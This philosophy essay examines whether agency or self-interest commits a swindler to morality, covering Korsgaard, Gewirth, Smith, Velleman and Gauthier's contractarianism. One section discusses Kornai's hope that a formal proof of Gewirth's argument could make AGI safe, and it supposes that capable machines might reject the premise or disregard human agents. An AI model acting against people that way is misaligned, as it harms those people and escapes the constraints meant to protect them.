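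Some philosophers try to close the gap by appealing to consistency. They argue that if my humanity makes my ends matter, then your humanity must make your ends matter too. Thomas Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* and the work of Alan Gewirth contain arguments of this kind. The usual reply is that consistency makes me admit only that your ends give *you* reasons. Allan Gibbard pressed an objection of this kind against Korsgaard in 1999. He uses the example of a coherent Caligula to argue that consistency allows not only egoism but much worse. The swindler can agree that the pensioners have excellent reasons to guard their savings and still be glad when they fail to do so.

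Korsgaard had already conceded the point in her lectures, where she says, "Consistency is not what forces us to share our reasons." She adds that an argument from consistency would give the wrong result even if it worked. It would show that I owe it to myself to treat you well, but it needs to show that I owe it to you.

### Whether reasons are public

Korsgaard's own attempt to close the gap begins with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose a man uses "S" to name a sensation that nobody else could ever identify. He says "S" whenever he feels like it, and nothing else counts as using the word correctly. He can therefore never use it incorrectly, so it has no meaning. On Korsgaard's reading, meaning requires someone to lay down a rule and someone who could break it. She thinks the same is true of reasons. Within one person, the thinking self lays down what to do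 and the acting self may disobey. But if I can bind myself in this way, she argues, I must be able to bind you in the same way.

Korsgaard then points out how hard it is to keep other people's reasons from affecting us. If someone says "Picture a yellow spot" to a person who knows English, he will probably picture one. If someone calls his name in the street, he can walk on, but he will be ignoring the caller, and he will probably feel he should give a reason, such as being late for an appointment. Korsgaard takes this to suggest that the caller gave him a reason, since people offer reasons in return for reasons.

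The egoist can reply that all this is only psychology. People give in easily to one another, which is why telephone fraud works. Korsgaard answers with an example in which you ask a stranger who is tormenting you how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think his tormentor was obliged to stop. He would think this because he is a person, not because he is himself in particular, so he has to admit that other people can put him under the same obligation. Korsgaard thinks he can't escape by saying "But I am me, after all", because in hearing your words as words he has already acknowledged that you are both someone.

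A reason can be "public" in the sense that everybody can understand it or in the sense that it has force for everybody. Pauer-Studer points out that a reason is public in the first sense if its owner can communicate it, and people can communicate purely selfish reasons. Everyone at the bank can understand why the swindler wants the money. Wittgenstein's argument, if sound, rules out reasons that nobody else could understand, but the egoist doesn't claim to have any. To reach the moral law, Korsgaard needs reasons that are public in the second sense, and being understandable doesn't make a reason public in that sense.

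The appeal to resentment is more promising, because most people who wrong others do resent being wronged. Suppose the swindler's partner runs off with her share and she is outraged. If she thinks he had a reason not to cheat her simply because she is a person, she has accepted a principle that also covers the pensioners, and she is inconsistent. But she could instead resent him because he broke his word to her after she had kept hers. Or she could feel no resentment and treat thieves as she treats hail, as something to insure against. Neither response requires her to hear the pensioners' words as noise. She has to understand their hopes and fears quite well to deceive them.

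### Sharing reasons with oneself

Korsgaard makes a different argument in *Self-Constitution*, using the example of a teacher and a student looking for a time to meet. Each has to treat the other's commitments as bearing on the decision they are making together, and if either fails to turn up, both have failed to do what they set out to do. Korsgaard concludes that people who act together have to adopt each other's reasons and respect each other's humanity.

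The swindler can decline to act together with the pensioners, but Korsgaard replies that everyone has to cooperate with themselves. The swindler's plan for next year will succeed only if her future self carries it out. Korsgaard also thinks the swindler cannot limit her respect to herself, because who she is depends on choices she has not yet made, so the line between herself and others is not fixed in advance.

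Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, calls this argument ingenious but unsound. He imagines settlers on a prairie who have begun building houses before there are any property lines. If a neighbour suggests joining forces, perhaps to build a duplex, a settler can answer that he would rather work on his own house, even though it hardly exists yet. Similarly, a person can rule out sharing her reasons with a particular neighbour without knowing exactly what she will become.

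Walden also compares the argument to the ancient puzzle about baldness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald. Likewise, the lack of a sharp line around the people whose reasons I have to share doesn't mean that I have to share everyone's. These objections look decisive. Even if the swindler has no idea what sort of person she will be at seventy, she knows she will not be one of the forty people she robbed.

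### How anyone can act badly

If Korsgaard's argument did show that willing anything commits an agent to the moral law, it would raise another problem. If nobody can act without following that law, then the swindler, who doesn't follow it, has not acted, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame her for the fraud.

Korsgaard answers that action comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, but a bad one by the standard that makes it a house. Bad actions likewise unify their agents as the ones who act, but less well than good actions would. Korsgaard borrows a scheme from Plato's *Republic*, which compares badly governed souls with badly governed cities. In this scheme, a person ruled by honour, by prudence, by whatever desire comes along or by a single obsession still has a law, but it is the wrong one.

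This explains how bad action is possible, since a standard can apply to something that falls short of it. But wickedness may not make people less unified. Pauer-Studer notes that people with evil ends often reflect carefully and plan well, and seems right that they can be as unified as anyone. If unity is the measure, the swindler acts more fully than an honest clerk who discovers the fraud and dithers for a month before going to the police.

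A defender of Korsgaard might follow Plato further and say that a soul ruled by prudence only suppresses its other desires, and will lose its unity when circumstances change. Perhaps the swindler will drink herself to death once she is rich and no longer has a reason to be careful. Some swindlers may well end like that, but so do some honest people, and other swindlers retire happily. Even if she did, the cause would be her lack of purpose, not the wrong she did to the pensioners.

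Pauer-Studer also objects that if governing oneself just is following the categorical imperative, nobody can govern herself by the wrong law. If people can do so, self-government does not by itself entail morality. Korsgaard can soften this objection with her own distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law. The swindler complies with the categorical imperative because she acts on a law, but she violates the moral law because her law leaves out the pensioners. Her action is then defective *as an action*, however, only if agency also requires the moral law, which is what the argument about public reasons needed to show.

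Pauer-Studer instead takes the moral law to be constitutive of morality, not of agency. She distinguishes rules that make up a practice from rules that guide people within it. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but one who runs out of the building with the ball has stopped. Similarly, someone who lies to get out of a dinner breaks a moral rule without leaving the practice of morality. Someone who rejects the idea of living by rules that others could accept may cease to be a *moral* agent, but he is still an agent, and his crimes are still attributable to him.

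According to Pauer-Studer, people nevertheless have a reason to join the practice. They are all affected by what others do, and without common rules each would be at the mercy of other people's arbitrary wills. She thinks nobody could reasonably reject principles that protect everyone from this. But she accepts that no argument can make a commitment to morality inescapable, and she says philosophers should not look for one, because it would leave no room for bad action.

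This account of wickedness is more believable than Korsgaard's, but it gives up the commitment claim. The swindler has a reason to want other people to respect her, but she already gets their respect by hiding what she does. Pauer-Studer insists that the reason to join is not merely to get respect. The swindler may have such a reason, but ignoring it doesn't contradict anything she accepted by acting.

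### Agents who need other agents

Korsgaard starts with an isolated agent, and perhaps that is why she cannot show that the swindler has any obligation to the pensioners. Walden thinks so, as does Samuel (2023) in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*. Both revive the idea, found in Kant's successors J. G. Fichte and G. W. F. Hegel, that nobody can be an agent without other people.

Walden's argument begins with what it takes to have an intention. Suppose Nigel intends to blow up Windsor Castle. Something must make his intention about that castle rather than Buckingham Palace. His private conviction isn't enough, since a bad guidebook may have led him to confuse the two. What he intends must depend on facts others could observe, such as where he plants his bombs. These facts count towards one intention rather than another only as part of an interpretation that makes sense of him as a whole.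 If the bombs contain paint and Nigel is an artist, he intends something different. So an agent must be someone a fully informed interpreter could understand.

Walden then turns to reflective agents, who have to take account of the conditions their actions depend on. Some of these conditions are brute facts. A man with an injured hamstring can't dive for a ball, whatever anyone thinks. Others depend on people with a certain standing, as being out in baseball depends on the umpire. Walden thinks being interpretable is more like being out, because interpretation is a shared practice in which other people have standing as interpreters. A reflective agent must therefore recognise that they have some authority over what her actions amount to. From this he hopes to derive a general duty to respect persons, but not a long list of moral rules.

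Other people do seem to matter to agency in some such way, and the conclusion is at least about them. But the authority to interpret someone is narrow. A player can accept the umpire's right to call him out without accepting that he must not steal the umpire's savings. The swindler is also very easy to interpret, since her plan would be clear to a detective who knew all the facts. She hides it from her victims, but Walden allows that people can mislead their actual interpreters and remain agents.

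Samuel makes agents more dependent on others than Korsgaard does. Korsgaard thinks that a person first steps back from her own inclinations and then discovers that others can do the same. Samuel thinks that she can step back only because other people have answered her, disagreed with her and treated her as someone whose view counts. Agents have to recognise one another together, in the way that two friends watching a sunset are each aware of watching it with the other, rather than just happening to look the same way.

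This helps with a worry Samuel raises about Korsgaard. If someone promises herself to smile at strangers and then scowls at one, she has broken a promise about the stranger, but not one she made to him. Duties that come from a person's need to stay unified as an agent may likewise be owed only to herself, even when they concern other people. Korsgaard criticised arguments from consistency for this same fault. If relations with others are part of agency from the beginning, it may be possible to explain how people can owe things to each other.

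But Samuel thinks that particular duties come from ways of life, not from mutual recognition alone. Mutual recognition can develop into different ways of life, just as the human capacity for language can develop into English or Mandarin. For example, a passer-by who walks into a courtroom and starts describing the crime is not a witness, because nobody has called him as one. Samuel thinks that being a person among persons is also a position like that of a witness, though a very general one. People arrived at it through a long history, and it is still incomplete.

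On this view the swindler can owe the pensioners something, since she lives in a society that recognises them as persons. She relies on that recognition herself when she opens an account or signs a contract. But her duty comes from her society's way of life, and another society might recognise only fellow clansmen and treat everyone else as a legitimate target. A swindler who lived there and robbed only outsiders could be fully an agent, since her clansmen would recognise her. Samuel admits that his view offers no standpoint outside history from which to condemn a whole social order, and that this will trouble people the order oppresses.

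### The swindler's principle

The swindler's principle might be "I will deal honestly with people I need and take what I can from the rest, so as to be comfortable when I am old." It covers many cases and requires her to resist temptation. It also expresses how she sees herself, since she would be ashamed to grab money like a pickpocket. She can grant that other people have reason to act on the same principle, even against her. Korsgaard's arguments do not show that she contradicts herself in holding all this, provided she never claims that others must spare her because she is a person.

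That proviso matters because it is difficult to live among other people and never make such a claim. A swindler who says "You can't treat people like that" when the police search her house has made one. Korsgaard's arguments therefore work against many actual wrongdoers, because of what they happen to believe about how others should treat them. To establish the commitment claim, she would have to show that nobody could act without such beliefs.

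Some Kantians would say that this asks too much of the argument. According to Schafer (2019), Kant did not aim to refute every kind of moral sceptic, since he thought that people learn what practical reason is through their awareness of the moral law. Samuel similarly reads Korsgaard as explaining why morality binds agents and does not strike them as a set of alien facts. Such an explanation could be illuminating for people who already feel bound by morality, but the swindler, who does not, could accept all of it as an account of other people.

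## Other arguments from the nature of agency to moral requirements

Korsgaard's agents reflect on their impulses, govern themselves by laws and share their reasons with others. Other philosophers have tried to reach morality from a simpler picture of agency. Alan Gewirth starts from people acting for purposes, Michael Smith from the Humean account of action, and David Velleman from the wish to make sense to oneself. Like Korsgaard, they are usually called constitutivists, because they think norms for action follow from what it is to be an agent.

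### Gewirth's argument for rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), Gewirth addresses anyone who acts voluntarily and can reason about it. He asks such a person to follow an argument in the first person:

1. I am doing something voluntarily for a purpose.
2. I regard the purpose as good, at least in the sense that I value it enough to pursue it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
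4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

A right here is a claim on other people, who have a duty not to interfere. Gewirth claims only that the agent must regard her purpose as good if she pursues it, not that it really is good. His conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, is likewise about what every agent must accept on pain of contradiction. It requires people to respect the freedom and well-being of those they deal with as well as their own.

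The first four steps describe the swindler fairly well. She values a comfortable old age, and she could not pursue it if she were imprisoned or in a coma. The last step is also strong, provided she accepts the fifth. Suppose she says that she has a right to freedom because she is clever. She would have to agree that a stroke that made her less clever could end that right, yet she would presumably still object to being locked up. The usual reply to arguments from consistency, that other people's ends give reasons only to them, doesn't help her. If she claims a right against everyone else, she must accept, to be consistent, that the pensioners have a right against her.

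The weakest step is therefore from "I must have my freedom" to "others owe it to me". Two castaways might have one flask of water, with each certain to die without all of it. Each can think he must have the water without thinking the other has a duty to hand it over. He may even expect the other to fight for it, and not feel wronged if the other does.

Gewirth replied that if the swindler denies that others ought to leave her freedom alone, she must accept that they may take it away. She would then be accepting that she may be without it, although she has just said that she must have it. But when she accepts that others "may" take her freedom, she need only mean that no duty forbids it. She can believe this and still do everything she can to stop them, as a castaway can hold on to the flask with both hands. Gewirth's reply works against people who already think that others need permission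 to harm them, but the swindler doesn't have to think this.

Some critics have objected to the conclusion instead. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, quotes Bond's complaint that Gewirth turns wickedness into "a kind of intellectual incompetence". He also quotes Nielsen, who was sure the argument went wrong somewhere and thought the task was to find where. This is difficult because the full argument takes up 380 pages.

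### Checking the argument by computer

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller 2019) formalizes Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant called Isabelle/HOL. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from axioms and definitions that its users have written down. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller chose Gewirth's argument as a hard test for their methods and say that they do not aim to defend it. An ordinary laptop can check the finished proof in under a second.

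To make the argument valid, they had to supply premises that Gewirth had left unstated. Three of them matter most:

- If something is good for an agent as a matter of definition, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it also ought to be possible. This is a variation on Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can".
- Someone interferes with a state of affairs if and only if that state of affairs is no longer a real possibility.

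The proof starts from the claim that an agent needs freedom and well-being for every purpose, which makes them good for her by definition. The first premise then implies that she ought to have them, the second that it ought to be possible for her to have them, and the third that it ought to be the case that nobody interferes. The formal version defines a right as an obligation that nobody interfere, so she has a right to her freedom and well-being.

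Writing the argument out this way makes it easier to see that the disputed step is the first premise. The swindler can agree that she ought, for her own purposes, to look after her freedom. But in the premise, "ought" applies to whatever *any* agent necessarily values, regardless of anyone's purposes. Anyone who accepts the premise has therefore already accepted that the pensioners ought to have their freedom and well-being.

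In the comments in their proof file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say that the generalisation from "I" to everyone is purely logical and uses no universal moral principle. This is true of the final step, but an earlier premise is very like such a principle. They describe that premise as an addition needed to make the proof correct, and as the weakest they had been able to find. Someone may yet find a weaker one, but it would still have to support the inference from what an agent needs to what others owe her.

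The premise about interference illustrates a different limit of machine checking. Because it is an "if and only if" claim, it implies that whenever someone's well-being becomes impossible, somebody has interfered with it. On this premise, if a landslide buries a hiker, somebody must have interfered with her. That is false, and although a more careful definition might avoid the problem, a proof assistant cannot detect it, because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the axioms, not whether the axioms are true.

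Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a second program to check that their axioms are consistent. It found a small model, with one individual and two possible worlds, in which all the axioms hold. The proof therefore does not work merely because its premises contradict one another, which would allow anything to be proved from them. But consistent premises can still be false, as the premise about interference shows.

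### Kornai's use of the argument

Kornai hoped that Gewirth's argument could make artificial general intelligence safe, by which he meant artificial agents at least as capable as humans of acting for purposes and reasoning about the consequences. He concluded that only mathematics could guarantee safety, because no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. He estimated that safety requires no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, while physicists know most physical constants to only nine or ten digits.

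Kornai's model was the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, which limits every machine, whatever its intelligence or goals. He argued that if Gewirth's conclusion were also a theorem, any machine that acts for purposes and can follow the proof would have to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. For such machines, the argument would "trump" Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Kornai made this conditional on a formal proof, which nobody had yet produced.

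The comparison with geometry breaks down because no agent can square the circle, whether or not it accepts the proof, but an agent that accepts Gewirth's proof can still interfere with people. A proof of the commitment claim would therefore not establish the prediction claim. Kornai partly recognises this, saying that the "pain" of self-contradiction is relatively mild and that agents live with contradictions all the time. He also worries that a machine might not recognise human beings as agents, or that a loose group of machines might deny that there is any single "I" to which the argument applies.

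Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call their formalisation a first step towards assessing Kornai's claim, and say its merits don't depend on that claim. The result is not very encouraging for Kornai, who wanted every premise to have empirical support. The proof assumes that whatever an agent necessarily values ought to be the case, and it is hard to see what evidence could show this. A machine could understand the proof perfectly and still reject this premise without contradicting itself.

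### Smith's ideal agent

Smith's argument is about what an ideal agent would want. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he asked whether reason can criticise what people want for its own sake. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) says that his earlier answer was wrong and that the metaphysics of agency offers a more promising one.

Davis (2016) sets out the argument in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* The argument starts from the standard story of action, which goes back to Hume and on which a movement is an action if a desire and a belief combine in the right way to produce it. Smith adds that anyone who understands the word "agent" knows roughly what makes a good one, as with "toaster" or "burglar". A good agent is good at knowing the world she lives in and at getting what she wants in it. This standard is not yet moral, and the swindler meets it very well.

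These two abilities can conflict. Suppose a father wants above all to believe that his son is innocent of a crime. If he is good at getting what he wants, he will believe it even when the evidence points the other way, and then he will be bad at knowing the world. Smith solves this by giving the ideal agent another, stronger desire not to interfere with his own ability to form beliefs on the evidence. Since the same conflict could arise later, the agent will also want to keep this ability in the future.

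Smith then extends the argument to other people. An agent relies on others not to drug or deceive her, much as she relies on her earlier self not to have ruined her mind. Smith thinks it would be arbitrary to care about one kind of interference and not the other. He concludes that an ideal agent wants not to interfere with anyone's rational capacities and wants to help everyone have them.

He also holds that a person's reasons depend on what an idealised version of her would want. If the argument works, the swindler has reason not to deceive the pensioners, even if none of her actual desires counts against doing so. Deception would be a clear case of interference because it gives people false beliefs.

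The resulting morality would still be somewhat unusual. Davis points out that it concerns people's rational capacities and not their well-being, so it might provide little basis for objecting to hurting someone in a way that left her able to think and act. The two requirements can also conflict. If a friend wants to take a drug that will damage her mind, stopping her interferes with her choice, but letting her take it fails to protect her capacities. Davis argues for a presumption against interfering in such cases.

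### Whether the argument reaches other people

The main difficulty is the move from the agent's own capacities to everyone else's, which Michael Bukoski attacks in *A Critique of Smith's Constitutivism* (2016). According to Lindeman's *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, Bukoski objects that Smith has to assume an agent is related to other people in much the same way as she is to her later self. The obvious difference is that she will *be* that later self. Unless Smith can explain why this doesn't matter, his argument supports concern only for the agent's own capacities. He could insist that favouring oneself is arbitrary, but that would assume the impartiality he is trying to derive.

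Lindeman also reports an objection to the earlier step from present to future. A good missile destroys itself when it hits its target, so something can be good of its kind without preserving itself. Lindeman answers that even a missile's guidance system must last until its job is done. The job of an agent's capacities is never done, because the things people want for their own sake, such as friendship or health, are not tasks they can finish. This seems a good answer for most human beings, and it gives an ideal agent some reason to look after her own mind.

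Lindeman then tries to extend the concern to other people without claiming that they are just like the agent's future self. An ideal agent has whatever she needs to remain ideal, as far as this is in her control, and she cannot know whose help she will need. One of the pensioners, for example, might some day be the only witness who can clear the swindler of a murder she didn't commit. This is very unlikely, but Lindeman thinks an ideal agent has to be ready for every possibility. It is therefore safest for her to want everyone's capacities to remain intact.

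This is Smith's best available reply, but it has a serious problem. The same pensioner, with her mind intact, might work out who took her money and have the swindler locked up or worse. If the argument counts every way other people's capacities could help the swindler, it should also count every way they could harm the swindler. An ideal agent might then want some people to stay confused. Lindeman mentions this difficulty in a footnote and says Smith must explain it.

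Even if he could, the explanation would be odd. The ideal agent would want the pensioners' minds intact for their own sake, but this desire would make her ideal only because it protected her own functioning. Korsgaard thought arguments from consistency could show only that people owe it to themselves to treat others well, and Smith's argument seems open to the same objection.

Another of Smith's arguments relies less on what people can do for one another. Suppose the swindler starts writing her memoirs at forty and changes so much by eighty that, on some views of personal identity, a different person finishes them. At forty she would still want that person to be able to think clearly. Perhaps, then, her concern for her future self depends less on their being the same person than it seems to. But the woman of eighty would be continuing something the swindler began, unlike the pensioners, so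 the example extends the swindler's concern only to people who take over her projects, which leaves out most people.

Lindeman is not convinced that Smith's project succeeds, but her defence shows that the argument is better structured than Bukoski allowed, especially where it concerns the agent's own future.

### Making sense to oneself

Velleman expects less from the nature of agency. He had already argued that the man who smashes crockery in despair does what makes sense to him, not what seems good. He developed this into a general account in *How We Get Along* (2009). As Paakkunainen (2018) explains in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, Velleman thinks every action involves a drive towards self-understanding. This drive affects which desires people act on and how they fit them together. An action is better, as an action, the more it helps the agent understand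 what she is doing. For example, a woman who sees herself as having quit smoking can more easily make sense of refusing a cigarette than accepting one.

Velleman compares agents to actors who have to improvise together, each playing himself. It is hard for an actor to keep up a part that the others can't follow. Velleman thinks this favours ways of living that people can share and be open about, and so favours morality without requiring it. Unlike an honest woman, who has only one part to play, the swindler has to play an honest customer at the bank and a thief at home, and remember who has seen which part.

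It is unclear how much this counts against the swindler. A double life is harder to keep track of, but spies manage it and often know exactly what they are doing and why. After two years of careful planning, the swindler probably understands herself better than most people do. If she suddenly felt sorry for the pensioners and gave up the fraud, she might find that more puzzling than the fraud. Velleman's standard would then count against the decent act, at least until she came to see herself differently.

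Velleman's best reply is that people in a community keep adjusting their expectations to one another, and over generations they may settle on more open and more widely shared ways of living because these are easier to understand. That may well happen, but the members of a clan that robs only outsiders may also understand one another perfectly. Velleman can accept this, because he claims only that agency favours morality. Paakkunainen notes that the pursuit of self-understanding need not amount to a recognisably moral life. Velleman's account is easier to believe than Korsgaard's or Gewirth's, but it supports something closer to a cautious version of the prediction claim than to the commitment claim.

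Paul Katsafanas defends a related view, based on Nietzsche, in *Agency and the Foundations of Ethics* (2013). He thinks that people who act aim to meet and overcome resistance, and also to act in ways they would still approve of if they knew more about their motives. Values that lead people to avoid every difficulty therefore do badly by the standards of agency. But these standards do not directly give anyone a duty to the pensioners, and a fraud that takes two years to plan would meet the standard of overcoming resistance better than snatching a handbag would.

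### How much morality comes out

Constitutivists agree that some reasons follow from the nature of agency, but disagree about which ones. Smith's *The Magic of Constitutivism* (2015) leaves open whether these reasons are Kantian, hedonistic or a matter of fulfilling desires. Constitutivists' conclusions seem to depend largely on how much they assume about agency.

In general, the less a theory assumes about agency, the less morality it can derive from it. As Paakkunainen describes James Dreier's view, being an agent involves being disposed to take what one recognises as the means to one's desired ends. The swindler fits this description exactly, and no moral requirement follows from it. Velleman adds a drive towards self-understanding and derives some pressure towards morality. Korsgaard holds that agents live by laws and share their reasons. If that were true of everyone who acts, the whole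 moral law would follow.

Gewirth begins with people who merely act for purposes and ends with universal rights, so he seems to be an exception. But the computer version reaches those rights only by assuming that whatever an agent necessarily values ought to be the case. Without that premise, the argument shows only that an agent needs freedom and well-being and will try to secure them, which adds very little to Dreier's picture.

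Smith's argument is a more plausible exception to this pattern. He starts from an account of action that Hume's followers accept and adds nothing openly moral. If the first half of his argument works, everyone has reason to protect their own ability to know the world, whether or not they care about that ability. This is a substantial conclusion, since Hume would have denied it, but it is a requirement of prudence. To get a moral requirement, Smith has to show that the swindler's dependence on other people counts in the pensioners' favour. That is hard to show, since she chose to rob them partly because she could do without their help.

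## The view that self-interested planners have reason to accept moral constraints

The swindler keeps her word to her partner, even when it costs her money, because she needs him. Contractarians, who follow Thomas Hobbes, think much of morality can be based on reasons like hers. They argue that people with no moral concern do better if they become disposed to keep agreements, provided enough others do the same. This argument doesn't depend on finding a moral commitment hidden in the swindler's will. Foot had once claimed that justice benefits the just, and contractarians try to support a similar claim with a calculation.

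The best-known version is David Gauthier's. In 1967 he wrote that nobody could have a non-moral reason to be moral, because it seemed paradoxical that considerations of advantage could justify accepting a real disadvantage. In *The Incompleat Egoist* (1983), he took this back and argued that even an egoist has such a reason. He set out the full theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

### Why egoists do badly together

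Suppose the swindler and her partner have agreed to pool their takings and split them equally. Each can hand over everything or cheat by holding some back. The outcome is worth 2/3 to each if both are honest and 1/3 to each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it is worth 1 to the cheat and 0 to the other. The swindler does better by cheating whether her partner is honest (1 rather than 2/3) or cheats (1/3 rather than 0), and the same is true for him. So they both cheat and get 1/3 each, although they could have had 2/3 each by being honest.

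Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if neither confesses than if both do.

Larger groups face the same problem. In an example Gauthier adapts from Russell Hardin, ten people can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good, and every unit is worth $1 to each of them. If they all pay, each comes out $5 ahead. But if *n* of the others pay, a person gains *n* dollars by not paying and only *n* − 4 by paying. Each person is $4 better off not paying, so nobody pays and nobody gains anything.

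The ten do worse as a group than they might, but Gauthier saw that this doesn't show that egoism defeats itself, because each has done the best she could given what the others did. An egoist can fairly say that other people's choices have hurt her and that her own have not. To persuade her, one has to show that she herself would gain by being different.

### The constrained maximiser

Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser does whatever benefits her most on each occasion. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she would gain more by cheating them, and otherwise does whatever benefits her most.

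If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, constraint would obviously pay. Constrained people would cooperate with one another and get 2/3, while straightforward maximisers, whom nobody would trust, would get 1/3. Real people are at best "translucent", in Gauthier's term, because others can often guess their intentions but cannot be sure. In *Morals by Agreement* he therefore made the comparison depend on three quantities:

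- *p* is the chance that two constrained people who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximiser who meets a constrained person will manage to exploit her.
- *r* is the share of constrained people in the population.

In all other meetings both sides cheat and get 1/3. A constrained person therefore starts from 1/3, gains another 1/3 when she cooperates with one of her own kind, and loses 1/3 when someone exploits her. Her expected payoff is 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3. A straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3, and he gains 2/3 whenever he exploits a constrained person, so he can expect 1/3 + 2*rq*/3. Constraint pays if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Dividing by *rq* gives the condition:

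*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

If half the population is constrained, constrained people do better than straightforward maximisers only if recognition is more than three times as likely as exploitation. If constrained people recognise each other 80 per cent of the time and straightforward maximisers exploit them 20 per cent of the time, a constrained person's expected payoff is about 0.43 and a straightforward maximiser's is 0.40. If the rate of exploitation rises to 30 per cent, the payoffs are 0.42 and 0.43, so straightforward maximisers do better.

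The condition is much harder to meet where few people are constrained. If only one person in ten is constrained, recognition has to be more than eleven times as likely as exploitation. As the constrained share of the population rises, the required ratio falls towards a minimum of two. So even when almost everyone is constrained, a cheat does better if he manages to exploit them more than half as often as they manage to cooperate with each other.

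The calculation also treats *r* as fixed, which suits a newcomer joining a population whose habits are settled. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) objects that the argument may apply only to such a case, where the others are simple rule-followers and not rational actors themselves. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, each person's best choice depends on what the rest choose. For example, when recognition is four times as likely as exploitation, constraint is the better choice only if more than a third of the population is constrained, so below that share a self-interested person has no reason to be among the first to adopt it.

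In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) objects that Gauthier does not explain how people internalise the disposition. He suggests that repeated dealings produce social conventions, which support cooperation and help people learn whom they can trust. This is a more believable account of how a population might get past the threshold. It makes the case for honesty depend on living somewhere with suitable conventions, though most people do.

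### Keeping the agreement when the time comes

Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help, but once the first farmer's harvest is in, he has nothing to gain by helping his neighbour. The neighbour foresees this and refuses to help him, and both lose their crops. If the first farmer were a constrained maximiser, and his neighbour could see that he was, they would save both harvests. But after getting his own harvest in, the first farmer would still do better for himself by not helping his neighbour.

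According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier held that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to cooperate, it is rational to act on it afterwards. This is doubtful as a general rule. Parfit described a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that an armed robber will see that threats are useless. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Likewise, even if it was rational for the farmer to become someone who returns favours, returning this one may be a mistake.

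Jean Hampton raised a related problem for Hobbes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* also applies to Gauthier. If it is rational for people to break their agreements before there is a social contract, it will be rational for them to break the contract too. Constrained maximisation is meant to solve this, but Michael Moehler argues that it does so by moralising the account of practical reasoning. Gauthier later changed that account, and in 2013 he described rational agents as cooperators who look for an outcome that nobody could improve on for herself without making someone else worse off. On that description the farmer should get up, but a swindler who thinks that being rational means getting as much as she can for herself is unlikely to accept it.

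The problem is less serious for an agent that can bind itself. Peter Danielson treated constrained maximisation as a design for a computer program that can read another program before deciding whether to cooperate with it. Two such programs may never move if each waits to see what the other will do, but he found a version that cooperates with copies of itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can commit themselves irrevocably than if they always follow the intentions they have at the time. Gauthier's argument is therefore more convincing about what sort of agent to be, or to build, than about what an agent should do once the other party has kept its side of the bargain.

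### Whom it pays to cheat

The swindler may accept that people benefit from constraint on average, but think she is better than average at deceiving people. Suppose again that half the population is constrained, with recognition at 80 per cent and the usual rate of exploitation at 20 per cent. Her expected payoff would be 0.43 if she became constrained. If she can exploit constrained people more than three times in ten, she will do better by only seeming constrained.

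A defender of Gauthier can reply that false appearances are hard to keep up and that honest people have strong reason to get better at spotting cheats. This gives most of us, who are poor liars, a good reason to be honest, but it cannot show that a very good liar is making a mistake.

The swindler also has more than two dispositions to choose from. Danielson favoured a strategy he called reciprocal cooperation, which means cooperating only with those who would cooperate if you did *and would stop if you didn't*. With someone who would cooperate regardless, a constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 2/3, while a reciprocal cooperator cheats and gets 1. The swindler's policy is much like reciprocal cooperation. She is honest with her partner, who would turn on her if she cheated him, but she cheats the pensioners, who will go on trusting the bank whatever she does. So where people can tell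 whose cooperation depends on theirs, self-interest may favour being honest with the wary and cheating the trusting, which is not the policy moralists hoped to justify.

### People with little to offer

Even if cheating were always easy to detect, contractarian morality would protect only those whose cooperation is worth having. It is rational to reach agreements with people who can repay you or make trouble for you. Some severely disabled people can do neither, and the same is true of animals and, in some versions of the objection, the global poor.

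Gauthier tried to keep some injustice out of the bargain by borrowing a condition from John Locke. Nobody may enter the bargain with gains made by leaving others worse off, so the swindler could not treat the pensioners' savings as hers before negotiations begin. Gauthier defended the condition on the grounds that people will not reliably keep to terms that rest on coercion. This gives the swindler good reason to worry about victims who can withdraw their cooperation, but little reason to worry about those who can't. Even if past injustice had no effect on the bargain, differences in talent could let some people dominate others again.

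Contractarians have replied that they can include more people than critics suppose. Lawrence Becker argued that many disabled people could contribute if others made suitable adjustments, and that a mutually advantageous insurance scheme could look after those who could not. But people who know they are healthy would see little point in paying the same premiums as everyone else. Another reply is that the powerful may insist on protection for those they care about. If Bob will not deal with Jane unless she leaves his dog alone, Jane has reason to do so. On this basis, a pensioner would be fairly safe from the swindler if she had a daughter in the police, but not if she had no family.

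### The agent who can take what it wants

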